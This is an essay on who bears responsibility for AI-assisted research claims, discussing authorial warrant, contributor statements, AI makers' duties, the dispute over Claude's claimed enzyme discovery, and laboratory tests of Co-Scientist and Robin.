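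### Authorial warrant

Mirończuk (2026), in *When disclosure rules are not enough*, develops the local option to address this. Anyone who delegates a task to an AI system must keep authorial warrant for the resulting claims, meaning the ability to understand, justify and defend them. The practical test is whether that person can reconstruct the reasoning behind a claim without treating the system's output as sufficient justification, even if they could not have produced the output from scratch. Mirończuk regards warrant as necessary but not sufficient for taking responsibility.

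When an author discloses that a model suggested some citations, readers still do not know whether she understands why those papers matter. Approving the final text is not enough either. Mirończuk contrasts research with the philosopher Luciano Floridi's account of "distant writing", in which a person specifies a literary work, selects from what a model writes and remains accountable for the result. A novelist can work that way because a novel, unlike a research paper, does not need evidence behind it.

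Mirończuk separates routine delegation from cognitive delegation. Routine delegation, such as formatting or language editing, does not normally affect the substance of the author's judgement. In cognitive delegation, the author uses the output as a basis for deciding which claims, sources, methods or interpretations should count. This is permissible, but the author must evaluate the output in a way that suits the task. The same software can be used for both kinds.

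Gathering references can be either kind. It remains routine if the author treats the agent's list as candidates, assesses each source herself and does a proper literature search where completeness matters. The muscle biologist opened all forty references and found that each supported its sentence, but she relied on the agent to choose them, so her check could not have revealed the failed trial that it left out. She should also have searched separately for trials of the tablet in muscle disease, including unsuccessful ones.

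Choosing the hypothesis is cognitive delegation when the choice rests on the agent's ranking. The lead researcher cannot explain why the agent ranked the diabetes tablet first, but she may still be able to explain why the tablet was worth testing. Saying that it came top of the list fails Mirończuk's test. She would pass if she answered that the tablet acts on a process known to be faulty in these patients and that its side effects are well understood, and had checked both points. In a creative problem-solving experiment by Wong and Qiu (2026), which Mirończuk cites, people who came up with their own ideas before using ChatGPT did best when they later worked alone. The experiment did not involve scientific research, but it gives the researcher some reason to write down her own candidates before she asks the agent.

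The test would be too strict if it required a rationale for every hypothesis. Drug laboratories have long screened thousands of compounds without a particular reason for each one, and nobody thinks this irresponsible. A researcher needs a rationale only if her paper offers one, so she can sometimes keep her claims warranted by claiming less.

Delegation is most likely to go wrong when the agent interprets the data, because the step from a result to a claim is harder to check separately than a reference or a hypothesis. Suppose the agent reads the cell data and concludes that the tablet protects muscle by improving its energy supply. The drug might instead have slowed the cells' growth or interfered with the dye that marks dead cells. Mirończuk recommends considering alternative interpretations. The researcher should be able to say which experiment rules out each alternative, and if any alternative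 has not been ruled out, the paper should report only the survival figures.

Mirończuk also suggests questioning researchers live, without AI help, about their evidence, assumptions and methods. Nobody has tested whether this measures warrant well. A quick learner could memorise the agent's argument and repeat it convincingly, and an honest one could overestimate her own understanding of it. Asking researchers about things the agent never mentioned would probably reveal more than asking them to explain the paper.

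### Contributor statements and guarantors

One way journals already divide responsibility is through contributor statements, which list what each person did. In 2017, Helgesson and Eriksson compared guidelines on how far each author is responsible for a paper and found that they disagreed. The Council of Science Editors held each author accountable for their own part, while the European academies' code of conduct made all authors fully responsible "unless otherwise specified". None of the guidelines made clear whether an ordinary contributor statement was enough to divide accountability between authors.

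Contributor statements also handle AI-generated hypotheses badly. A common category is "conceptualisation", and the lead researcher on the tablet paper would probably claim it because she accepted the agent's suggestion. That would conceal that a machine proposed the drug. A slightly longer entry, such as "Selected the drug from a list that an AI agent produced, and checked the evidence for it", would show readers the right person to ask.

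A guarantor is one person who vouches for the whole paper. Helgesson and Eriksson quote the *BMJ*'s requirement that this person "accepts full responsibility for the work and/or the conduct of the study". They think this can work for a small group but not for a large collaboration. People collaborate because they need expertise they lack, so the leader often cannot verify the others' work. Even when the leader can, checking everything would make collaboration very laborious. Helgesson and Eriksson accept that somebody must be in charge of the plan and of how the parts fit together, but do not think this person should take the blame for a colleague's hidden fraud.

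Habgood-Coote would replace authorship with four roles: contributor, spokesperson, writer and guarantor. His paper lists 41 contributors, including himself, but he alone fills the other three roles. Since contributors get credit without having to answer for the whole paper, a journal could in principle list an AI system as a contributor. He notes that it is not obvious that only humans should get credit, and mentions a publication that lists several bonobos as authors.

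Lloyd proposes naming a person to check AI content, which is another way to divide the work. But Lloyd would let a research assistant fill the role, and an assistant who can check references may not be able to defend the choice of drug.

### The joins between the parts

If everyone answers only for a part, it is possible that nobody answers for how the parts fit together. Habgood-Coote describes four ways in which a group of authors can share the duties that come with making a claim. Two of those duties are to defend or retract claims and to keep the paper coherent:

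| Arrangement | Who defends or retracts claims | Who keeps the paper coherent |
|---|---|---|
| All | Every author, for every claim | Every author |
| One | One author, for every claim | The same author |
| Distributed | Each author, for their own part | Each author, for their own part |
| Collective | The group as a body | The group as a body |

Under the distributed arrangement, every part can be sound while the paper is wrong. Suppose the cell researcher on the tablet paper correctly reports that the drug keeps muscle cells alive at a certain concentration, a pharmacologist correctly reports how much of it reaches the blood at the usual dose, and the statistician's analysis is also correct. But the concentration in the dish is fifty times higher than any the tablet produces in the body, and no one has compared the two numbers. The conclusion that an existing tablet could treat the disease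 is therefore unsupported, even though each contributor can truthfully say that their own part was correct.

Human teams also make this mistake without AI, but an AI agent makes it harder to notice because it can write a smooth paragraph connecting the two findings even if nobody has checked the connection. Mirończuk's account doesn't fully solve the problem, since it ties warrant to the claims within a person's contribution, and a paper's main conclusion may not fall within anyone's contribution.

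The obvious remedy is to treat the connection as another part of the work and assign it to a named person. She would have to explain why the results together support the conclusion, but would not need to check the cell counts or the statistics. Working out that explanation would probably have led her to compare the concentrations. *Creating a responsible authorship culture in science*, a set of recommendations from 2026, proposes something similar for corrections. It recommends that all authors answer for their own contributions, and that at least some be required to make sure questions about any part of the paper get an answer, even parts they did not work on.

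This should be manageable for a laboratory that tests one drug in one type of cell, but in radically collaborative research there may be nobody who could do it. One response is to hold the group responsible. *Responsibility in epistemic collaborations* (Palermos, 2022) defends the idea that a research team can be collectively responsible, and explores how its members might also remain responsible as individuals. But *Scientific Collaboration and Collective Knowledge*, Kasirzadeh's review of a book to which Huebner, Kukla and Winsberg contributed, notes that the three see difficulties in how a group author relates to its members and offer no remedy. A group can issue a retraction, but a person has to reply when a doctor asks why the trial excluded patients with kidney disease.

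### An AI system as a specialist colleague

The muscle biologist would rely on a pharmacologist colleague whose work she could not check, which raises the question of why she should treat an AI agent differently. An AI system is in one respect easier to assess than a colleague, because researchers can measure how well a model such as TxGNN recovers thousands of known treatments, and no one has a comparable measure for the pharmacologist.

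The pharmacologist, however, can be asked whether she left anything out, and she has reasons to answer honestly. An agent will also answer, but its reply is newly generated text that may not describe how it arrived at the ranking. Of the qualities Hardwig wanted in a colleague, only competence clearly applies to an AI system. Ratti (2018), in *Epistemic Trust*, argues that scientists should try to assess their peers' moral as well as epistemic character, and that senior co-authors who blindly trust a dishonest colleague share responsibility for the result. Scientists cannot assess an agent's moral character because it has none.

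A colleague also has a career to lose. Bertolotti observes that science thrives on mistakes, but that a scientist who leads an important programme and gets it wrong may never be hired again. That risk gives the pharmacologist a reason to raise her doubts before publication. An AI agent has no career, although the company that makes it could lose its reputation and customers.

The usual warning signs also do not work well for AI agents. Helgesson and Eriksson say that researchers should be alert to results that look a bit too good and to colleagues who produce more than they have time for. An agent that assembles forty references and a ranked list of drugs in two days always produces more than a person could, so its speed is not a warning sign.

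Helgesson and Eriksson also argue that co-authors are not to blame for misconduct they did not take part in, encourage or have reason to suspect, and that they need not check each other's work without such a reason. This seems right for human co-authors, partly because the guilty colleague can answer for what happened. An AI agent cannot, so its user should check its work more than she would check a trusted colleague's.

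An AI system may be more like a laboratory instrument than a colleague. Biologists rely on sequencing machines they could not repair, because somebody has measured how often the machines make mistakes on known samples. A prediction model with a narrow task can be a little like this. An agent built on a language model is much less so, because its error rate on questions about cancer drugs is a poor guide to how far to trust it on muscle disease.

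Under local responsibility, the muscle biologist does not have to become a pharmacologist, because the paper needs only one contributor who can defend the pharmacology. She can ask the colleague down the corridor to search for earlier trials, compare the doses and sign that part of the paper. This would use up some of the time the agent saved, and a small laboratory working on a rare disease may struggle to find a willing specialist.

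## The view that AI systems or their makers should answer

A pharmacologist can vouch for a paper's section on diabetes drugs without knowing how often the AI agent leaves out failed trials. The company that built the agent could measure that, but it does not sign for any part of the paper. Some people therefore look outside the laboratory for someone to hold responsible.

Discussions of this view often confuse the claim that an AI system should receive credit for its contributions with the claim that its maker should bear responsibility for the statements it generates. A person can accept either claim without the other. A journal could name the system as the source of an idea and still send every complaint to the human authors, while a court could make the company pay for harm from a paper that never mentions its system. The moral-agency argument against AI authors also applies to holding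 the system itself responsible, so on this view the duty would have to fall on the maker.

### Credit for the system

The best argument for crediting AI systems is accuracy. If the agent proposed the diabetes tablet and the paper names only people, readers get a false account of where the idea came from. Some machines have also done much more than suggest ideas. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* describes Adam, a robot that Ross King and colleagues built to study yeast genes. Adam stored competing hypotheses as logical statements, chose experiments that would distinguish between them, ran the experiments with laboratory robots and updated the probability of each hypothesis. A doctoral student who did the same work would expect to be first author. King regards Adam as the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge autonomously.

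Agents4Science, an online conference that James Zou and colleagues at Stanford University organised in 2025, put this into practice by requiring authors to list an AI system first and fill in a checklist of how much it had done at each stage. AI systems reviewed the papers, and human experts then judged the leading ones. The conference received more than 250 submissions and accepted fewer than 50. Human experts found some of the accepted work technically correct but unimportant.

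AI companies have no settled convention for authorship. Quanta Magazine reported in November 2026 that OpenAI signs mathematics papers as a company, while Anthropic lists its model Claude as the author.

Critics reply that AI systems contribute less than the credit given to them implies. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* points out that in the best-known successes, people specified the problem, provided the data and decided what would count as success. This doesn't settle who deserves credit, because supervisors often do the same for students who are still named as authors.

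A better objection is that an AI system has no career, so credit does nothing for it. Any reputation gained from naming the system goes to the company that sells it. Readers still benefit from knowing what the agent did, but they can learn that from a clear sentence in the methods section.

### Identifiers for AI authors

In *AICID*, Vidal and Monperrus (2026) propose giving every AI scientist a permanent public number, modeled on ORCID, the identifier that links human researchers to their publications. They don't take a side on whether journals should accept AI authors. They argue that any policy, including a ban, requires a way to tell AI authors from human ones, and that the two currently look the same in a database. In one experiment, Monperrus, Vidal and a colleague created an AI identity called Rachel, which published more than a dozen papers, gathered citations and received an invitation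 from a journal editor to review a paper.

Each record would contain the model's name and version, the date of creation and the name of at least one human operator, who would have to register the system with their own ORCID. If a paper contained fabricated data, an editor could use the number to find the operator. Publishers could also copy the number into an article's metadata, so that a search engine could mark the paper as AI-authored without analyzing its text.

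The scheme depends on people declaring their AI authors, and someone who wants to pass off an agent's paper as their own has no reason to register the agent. Vidal and Monperrus also let the operator decide when an updated system counts as a new one, so an operator whose agent had several retractions could register a replacement with a clean record. A suspicious editor could still look up what else that operator had registered.

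The number also leads to the operator, who in the hypothetical case is the lead researcher, the person this view was supposed to relieve of responsibility. Like the tracking identifier that Resnik and colleagues suggest, the number would be more useful when many papers share an error, because someone could then report it to the model's maker.

In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) suggest a more detailed way of tracing credit. Agents do much of their work through software, so a log could record each time one retrieves or builds on an earlier hypothesis. If a drug later made money, some of it could go to whoever had supplied the idea. Before anyone evaluated an idea, the system would also store a cryptographic fingerprint of the prompt, its context and the proposed experiment, to establish what was proposed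 and when. They accept that it is an open question how to give a lasting identity to agents that people can copy and that can create sub-agents or modify their own software.

### Why the maker might answer

The argument for the maker's responsibility rests mainly on control and knowledge. The company chooses the training data and how to tune the model. The muscle biologist sees one page of argument with forty references, while the company can run the agent on thousands of questions whose answers are known. If the agent habitually omits failed trials, its users encounter the fault separately and most never notice it, but the company could correct it for everyone.

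Users cannot fix some faults in AI systems. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* attributes part of the problem to the published literature, which mostly leaves out failures and the practical knowledge of laboratory workers. It cites a 2016 experiment in which a model trained on unpublished failed reactions did better than experienced chemists at predicting how to make new compounds of one type. An AI company could pay laboratories for such records and train on them, while the muscle biologist could at most paste a few into her prompt.

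A company can reasonably answer for general claims about its AI agent, such as how reliable it is on questions about drugs, and for faults it knew about and didn't disclose. Matthias's objection from the responsibility-gap debate applies to makers as well as users, since the manufacturer of a learning machine cannot predict what it will do. But a company can know how often its agent is wrong without predicting each output. The people who publish a particular hypothesis would still answer for it.

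This division of labour is sensible when the maker only supplies the tool. It stops working when the maker also announces a discovery.

### Anthropic's enzyme system

On September 23, 2026, Anthropic, which makes Claude, announced a new life sciences laboratory and one of its first results. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) credits Claude with having "autonomously discovered" the system, "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues give the technical account in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, a preprint released before peer review.

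Biotechnology companies widely use reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Scientists usually look for new ones with software that finds relatives of known systems and sorts them by features people chose in advance, so it misses unusual features that nobody thought to list. A human expert might notice these, but no expert can read billions of sequences. Yoon and colleagues wanted to know whether language models could find them.

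Constantin (2026), in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, describes the search based on the preprint. Claude was to search 1.9 billion clusters of similar proteins for reverse transcriptase systems that nobody had described. Agents running the Claude Mythos 5 model worked for 21.5 hours over 949 sessions without human input. One agent planned and carried out each task, and another reviewed it. They found about 200,000 clusters of reverse transcriptases, scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes and filed 19 reports for people to review. News reports such as The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026) give 3,500 families and 20 reports.

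An agent made the discovery during a side investigation. While reading raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme in a virus that infects bacteria, it wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems, searched the literature and filed a report. Anthropic named the family array-associated reverse transcriptases, or ART. An ART system has the enzyme, a partner gene and a row of evenly spaced DNA repeats.

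The row resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. In CRISPR, a similar row holds the guides that direct a protein to its target, but ART lacks the *cas* genes that normally accompany a CRISPR array. Anthropic's scientists found in laboratory tests that the ART array produces a set of distinct short RNAs. In published data from one virus, these made up up to 8% of the virus's RNA 15 minutes after infection.

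The team has not shown that the enzyme is active or that it acts on those RNAs, and Anthropic doesn't know what ART does. The evidence supports the claim that a virus carries these repeats beside this enzyme and makes RNA from them. It does not yet support any claim about gene editing, although many readers will think of gene editing when a headline mentions CRISPR.

"Autonomously" is accurate for the 21.5 hours between the brief and the reports, but people chose the enzyme family and the database, decided which reports to follow up and did the laboratory work. Reuters seems to have been more cautious in its story, which Deccan Chronicle published as *Anthropic Says Claude AI Helped Discover Novel Enzyme System* (2026).

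The preprint's title credits AI agents with the discovery, but its six authors are all people at Anthropic, who can answer questions about the work. Claude is not listed as an author. This is the opposite of the company's practice in mathematics and closer to what biomedical journals require.

### The reaction from biologists

Feng Zhang of MIT, a CRISPR pioneer, reviewed material on the enzyme system that Anthropic says its AI, Claude, discovered. He called the work an exciting example of AI agents contributing to biology (张, 2026, *AI智能体自主发现未知酶系统*, in China's *Science and Technology Daily*). In *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (*Smithsonian*), Bassi (2026) called it a major advancement because Claude did most of the work alone, but noted that the system may turn out to have no use.

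Other biologists were angry. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes a widely shared post in which a biologist argued that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what the cluster does. The chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly endorsed the post. MIT Technology Review itself complained that AI companies present their systems as discoverers when they could present them as tools, like microscopes.

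The microscope comparison understates the AI's role, because a microscope does not decide where to look and does not search the literature afterwards. But the history of CRISPR supports the biologist's point about function. Someone had to notice the repeats before anyone could ask what they were for. Decades later, the Nobel Prize went to Emmanuelle Charpentier and Jennifer Doudna, who had turned the system into a method for editing genes.

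### Mestre's claim

Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, told the *New York Times* that his team had already found the pattern. He had worked on the system for four years, according to the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı's account of the interview, *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog* (2026). His team had often used Claude in that work and had given it important findings, and he wondered whether Anthropic had learned from those conversations. The Irish Times carried the *New York Times* report as *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

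Anthropic denies learning anything from Mestre's conversations, but he has stopped using Claude. The dispute was still in the news on October 8, when Hunt (2026) reported on it in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*.

Mestre's team may have found the pattern first even if Claude learned nothing from them, because two groups studying the same viruses can notice the same repeats. If his findings were unpublished, an agent searching the literature could not have found them. Anthropic could then have been honest and fairly careful and still have announced something another laboratory already knew.

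Scientists usually give priority to whoever publishes first, which would favour Anthropic if Mestre had published nothing. But that convention assumes that whoever published first had no access to the other's notes. When a scientist discusses unpublished work with a company's AI system and the company then announces the same finding, people will reasonably ask whether the company had access to that work, even if it did not.

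Some evidence supports Anthropic's side. Yoon and colleagues report that, in the session transcripts, Claude found ART by examining the DNA directly. They also trace this behaviour to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA, which suggests the model could have spotted the pattern without help. But they cannot easily rule out that something in the training data made an agent more likely to look beside that enzyme or to consider the repeats worth reporting. All of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which has an obvious interest in the answer.

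### What a maker owes when it claims a discovery

Anyone who announces a discovery has a duty to check that it is new. A literature search is the minimum, but in an active field much of what specialists know is in unfinished manuscripts, so the discoverer should also ask a few groups that study these enzymes whether they have seen the pattern. Scientists often avoid asking because it reveals the finding, and a rival may not reply honestly. A company can take this risk more easily than a doctoral student, because its business does not depend on being first to report a finding about one family of viral enzymes.

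A company that claims its AI system made the discovery autonomously must also show that nobody had already given the system the answer, a duty human discoverers rarely have. It would have to search the training data for earlier descriptions of the pattern, including any user conversations it trains on, and let someone outside the company check the search. Until then, Mestre has to take Anthropic's word that the system was not given the answer, and readers have to take Mestre's word that he was first.

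The enzyme dispute raises questions that different people are in a position to answer:

| Question | Who can answer it |
|---|---|
| Does the array produce short RNAs? | The Anthropic scientists who did the tests, and any laboratory that repeats them |
| Had anyone seen the pattern before? | Specialists in the field, including Mestre |
| Did Claude's training include Mestre's findings? | Anthropic, or an auditor with access to its data |
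| Why did an agent notice the repeats? | Anthropic, which has the transcripts and can examine the model's internal signals |
| What does ART do? | Nobody at Anthropic yet |

If a university laboratory had found ART using a Claude subscription, it could have answered for its own experiments, but it would have had to ask Anthropic about the training data and the model's internal signals. Anthropic would have had no particular duty to reply. In science, a maker's responsibility could usefully consist largely of a duty to answer such questions, both from paying users and from people in Mestre's position.

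That would change the hypothetical case too. The lead researcher cannot say why the agent ranked the diabetes tablet first, but the agent's maker might be able to, at least roughly, if it kept the session records and had tools for examining the model. Even a partial explanation would help, such as that the agent had relied heavily on one paper that other scientists have since doubted.

### Terms of service

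AI makers commonly warn in their terms of service that output may be wrong, and leave users to check it before relying on it. In the hypothetical case, the lead researcher's university probably accepted such terms when it bought the agent. These terms are fairly reasonable for a general chatbot, whose maker cannot know that someone will use it to choose a drug for a rare disease.

But the warning is too general to help much. The muscle biologist already knows that the agent can be wrong, and she needs to know how often it omits unsuccessful trials. A company that sells an agent specifically for finding drugs, and advertises the drugs it has found, is also poorly placed to argue that all the checking was the customer's job.

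Terms of service also bind only the company and its customer. A scientist who wastes a year following up the tablet paper never agreed to them, and neither did a patient who takes the tablet, though the patient's claim is a matter of product liability. The terms do not help Anthropic in the enzyme dispute, because the company both made and used the system. Whoever is right about Mestre's conversations, there is no customer to whom Anthropic can shift responsibility.

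### Many makers behind one output

The AI system behind a hypothesis often has several makers. One company may have trained the language model and another built the agent around it, while a university maintains the knowledge graph that the agent uses. Each can plausibly blame the others for a bad suggestion.

The limited evidence on how much each part of an agent matters points towards the company that trained the language model. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* reports that, in the agent study by Ríos-García and colleagues, the base model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in task success, and the surrounding software for 1.5%. The agent's builder may still be at fault, for example if it chose a weak model or cut off a search too early.

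Even the company that trained the model may not know where a fault came from. Companies sometimes train a new model on another model's output, a technique called distillation. In a 2026 study, Cloud and colleagues trained a model only on number sequences that another model had generated, and it picked up a systematic tendency of the other model that nobody could have seen in any single sequence. If an agent undervalues older drugs for a similar reason, even a diligent company might not find a document or decision that caused it.

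A practical answer is for the company that sells the finished agent to respond to researchers first and then pursue its own suppliers, as a car manufacturer does when a parts maker supplies a faulty brake. The lead researcher would then have only one company to contact. This arrangement fails for a free agent that a few volunteers assembled from an open model, because nobody sold it and the volunteers may have moved on. Responsibility then goes back to the laboratory that decided to use it.

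### Sanctions

Nobody can usefully punish a model, so any sanction has to fall on a person or an organisation. The usual scientific sanctions work poorly on companies. A retraction can end a junior researcher's career but would barely affect a large AI company.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest financial incentives instead. When a discovery began to earn royalties, the market would hold some of them back and pay an independent laboratory to repeat the experiment. The claimant would receive the rest only if the repeat confirmed the result. An institution that sold access to its failed experiments would have to put down a deposit, which it would lose if an audit found that it had made them up. They concede that deposits favour rich institutions, which can afford to leave money locked up for longer.

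Withholding royalties would suit the diabetes tablet if a company licensed the idea, because the agent's maker would then have a reason to care whether the tablet works. It would have had no effect in the enzyme dispute, because ART earns no royalties and Anthropic got the publicity as soon as it announced the work, before any outside laboratory had repeated it. Anthropic could still lose the confidence of biologists, who are among the customers it wants for Claude, and it has already lost Mestre's confidence.

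## The view that testing matters and origin does not

The dispute over Anthropic's enzyme system was largely about who saw the pattern first, and how. People who hold the fourth view regard that as a question of credit, not responsibility. They argue that the repeats are in the virus's DNA regardless of who noticed them, and that scientists have to answer only for the evidence. On this view, a hypothesis may come from a textbook, a rival, a dream or a language model, and nobody has to answer for it while it is only a suggestion. A scientist becomes responsible for it when they assert it on the basis of evidence.

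In the hypothetical case, the lead researcher would have to defend her cell experiment and claim no more than it supports. She would not need to explain why the agent ranked the diabetes tablet first, and the agent's page of argument would count neither for nor against the tablet. But if she copied that argument into her paper, she would be asserting it and would need evidence for it too.

### Discovery and justification

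The philosopher Hans Reichenbach gave the distinction its usual names in *Experience and Prediction* (1938). The context of discovery is how a thinker arrives at a result, and the context of justification is how the thinker defends it before others. Reichenbach wanted philosophers of knowledge to study justification and leave discovery to psychologists. Karl Popper took a similar view in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, published in German in 1934. The stock example is the ring structure of benzene, which chemists accept even though August Kekulé said it came to him while he dozed and saw a snake seize its own tail.

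Reichenbach thought evidence could make a hypothesis more probable, while Popper held that passing a severe test shows only that a hypothesis has not failed yet. Popper's account is awkward for medicine, because anyone deciding whether to try a drug on patients wants to know how likely it is to work.

*Scientific hypothesis generation by large language models* (Abdel-Rehim, Zenil and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to AI. Language models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they produce statements that do not follow from their training text. False references are harmful, but the researchers argue that some hallucinations can be useful hypotheses if a laboratory tests them. They asked GPT-4 for pairs of affordable drugs that would together kill a line of breast cancer cells and spare a line of non-cancerous breast cells. They found none of its 12 pairs in the cancer literature.

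Some of GPT-4's reasons were poor. It paired furosemide, a diuretic, with mebendazole, a treatment for worms, because furosemide reduces the reabsorption of sodium. That happens in the kidney, but the drugs were tested on breast cells in a dish. The pair still scored 0.72, where any score above zero means that two drugs together did more than the better one alone. Three of the 12 pairs beat the established cancer drugs that served as positive controls. The researchers then gave GPT-4 the results, and three of its four new pairs scored above zero.

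Those counts make the evidence look stronger than it is. The best pair in the first round scored 4.83, and users of this software commonly treat scores below 10 as additive, meaning that the drugs do not really strengthen each other. The researchers also call the first round's positive pairs additive. They let GPT-4 choose the controls, and concede that choosing them themselves might have been wiser. On the testing view, that choice is a worse fault than a silly reason about kidneys, because only the test can justify the claim.

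### Trusting a method that nobody can inspect

Reliabilism, a theory of justification, fits this view well. In its simplest form, which the philosopher Alvin Goldman set out in 1979, it holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. People who know nothing about optics can therefore be justified in believing what they see.

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, extend this to computer simulations, which may involve too many steps for anyone to follow. They argue that a scientist can still be justified in believing the results if the simulation is reliable. They list four kinds of reason for thinking that it is:

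- Tests show that the software does its calculations correctly and that the results match the world.
- Models built on different assumptions give similar answers.
- The method has a record of earlier successes and failures.
- Experts who know the field and its models judge the method to be sound.

Unlike Mirończuk's authorial warrant, none of these requires anyone to reconstruct the reasoning behind a particular output. A reliabilist could also object that a model's record supports its individual outputs as well as the method in general, just as a thermometer's record is a good reason to believe today's reading.

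But a model that ranks possible drugs is usually wrong, even about those near the top of its list, whereas a good thermometer is nearly always right. By the reliabilist's own standard, the ranking may justify testing the diabetes tablet, but it doesn't justify believing that the tablet works. That belief has to rest on both the ranking and the experiment, and the experiment usually provides much more of the evidence.

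It is also hard to say which process has to be reliable. A suggestion from Co-Scientist about leukaemia can be described as the output of a language model, of a system that debates its own ideas, or of that system working with oncologists who choose from its list, and each of these processes has a different success rate. Philosophers call this the generality problem, and a handful of published successes does not solve it. Durán and the ethicist Karin Jongsma later defended the reliabilist account for medical AI, but added that a doctor needs more than a trustworthy result to be justified in acting on it.

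### Laboratory tests of Co-Scientist

In May 2026, *Nature* published papers on Co-Scientist and on Robin, a system from FutureHouse. According to *発見を導く経路*, the journal's Japanese summary of its July cover story, both teams stress that human scientists remain in charge.

In the leukaemia experiment, oncologists picked five of Co-Scientist's top 30 candidates for testing, and three succeeded. This is encouraging, but it does not show how much of the success was due to the system and how much to the oncologists' choices. Showing that would have required a comparison, such as five drugs drawn at random from the same list or five that the oncologists named unaided.

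Some candidates, such as the cancer drug binimetinib, already had laboratory evidence against leukaemia, while the experimental compound KIRA6 was new for this use. The request to the system had specifically mentioned the MOLM-13 cell line. Thakur (2026), in *When AI Starts Suggesting What Scientists Should Test Next*, reports that KIRA6 was most active in another line, KG-1a, and less active in MOLM-13 and HL-60. The researchers tested four leukaemia lines and a non-cancerous line for comparison.

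The liver study, published separately in *Advanced Science* in 2025, did compare the AI's choices with a human's. Gary Peltz of Stanford University was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), an essay on AI agents in science, describes how Peltz picked two drugs from his own reading and Co-Scientist picked three. Neither of Peltz's drugs helped, but two of Co-Scientist's blocked fibrosis in human liver cells and stimulated the cells to regenerate.

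This much-repeated story involves only five drugs. If two of the five work and neither chooser has any skill, there is a 30% chance that both are among the three Co-Scientist chose. Thakur adds that the study assessed 25 drugs in total, using organoids, which are small three-dimensional models of an organ grown from cells. These reproduce only some features of a liver.

The third case concerns phage-inducible chromosomal islands, stretches of DNA in a bacterium's chromosome that exploit phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, to move to other cells. One family of islands builds its own protein shell but needs a tail to enter the next cell. José Penadés's laboratory at Imperial College London had spent years finding out how the same islands came to be in different bacterial species. It had found, but not yet published, that the islands take tails from various phages, and that each kind of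 tail lets them enter different hosts.

Penadés put the question to Co-Scientist, which returned five explanations within two days and ranked the correct one first. He was so surprised that he emailed Google to ask whether it had accessed his computer, and Google said it had not. In *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*, Penadés and colleagues (2025) assess all five explanations and report that some of the other four opened new lines of research in their laboratories. *Cell* published both this paper and the one on the experiments.

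In Imperial College London's *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers*, Penadés explains that the team realised it had to set the system a problem it had already explored, so it chose a question that already had an answer. The experiments came before the AI's suggestion, so nobody could have designed or interpreted them to favour it. In that respect this is a cleaner test than the leukaemia one. But it covers only one question, so it shows that the system can succeed but not how often.

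### Laboratory tests of Robin

Robin starts with only the name of a disease. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) gave it dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness in older people. Its literature agents reviewed 151 papers and proposed ten mechanisms that might cause the disease, and a language model ranked experiments for studying them by comparing two at a time. The top choice was to help the retinal pigment epithelium, a layer of cells that supports the retina, swallow debris, a process called phagocytosis. After reviewing about 400 more papers, Robin proposed 30 existing drugs and ranked them the same way.

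When shown the same pair of hypotheses again, the language model that did the ranking chose the same one 88% of the time, compared with 61% for human experts. On average, 7.25 of its top ten hypotheses were also in the experts' top ten. Neither figure measures whether the drugs it preferred were more likely to work.

The team tested five of the 30 treatments in a line of retinal cells. One of them, Y-27632, increased phagocytosis. It inhibits ROCK, an enzyme that helps control the cell's internal skeleton. Robin then recommended measuring which genes the drug affected. The activity of *ABCA1*, a gene for a protein that pumps fats out of cells, rose threefold. In the next round, the team tested ten more drugs, and the best was ripasudil, another ROCK inhibitor, which is already approved in Japan to treat glaucoma.

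Robin's own analysis agent found that ripasudil increased phagocytosis 7.5-fold, whereas a human analysis found a 1.75-fold increase. The human subtracted a background signal and the agent did not, but Ghareeb and colleagues report that this signal was minimal, so it does not seem to explain the difference. If validation has to be independent of the AI system, the figure to quote is 1.75, because the 7.5 figure comes from the same system that proposed the drug.

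Other details limit what the experiment supports. The researchers used ripasudil at five times the concentration of Y-27632, and they accept that a definitive comparison would need other doses and longer exposure. Robin had suggested feeding the cells fragments of light-sensing cells, which they clear away in the eye, but the team used fluorescent beads made from bacteria because these were available. Cells that swallow more beads may not clear more debris from an ageing eye.

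In FutureHouse's announcement, *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*, Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2025) write that they tested ten candidates in the first round, whereas the preprint reports five. The preprint's list of drugs and doses contains 21 compounds, as one would expect from ten treatments in each round, since one first-round treatment combined two drugs. If testing is all that matters, the number of tests is among the first things a reader needs to know.

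The later *Nature* version added results from primary human retinal cells, which come directly from tissue rather than from a long-established laboratory line. It also proposed a second candidate, KL001, which acts on the cells' daily rhythm and has not yet been given to people. The preprint lists suggestions for ten more diseases, without laboratory results for any of them.

| Case | Suggestions | Tested | Result | Left untested |
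|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-Scientist, leukaemia | 30 leading candidates | 5 | 3 slowed cancer cells | 25 |
| Co-Scientist, liver fibrosis | 3 drugs | 3 | 2 reduced fibrosis | 0 |
| Co-Scientist, phage islands | 5 explanations | 1, before the system proposed it | Matched the experiments | Up to 4 |
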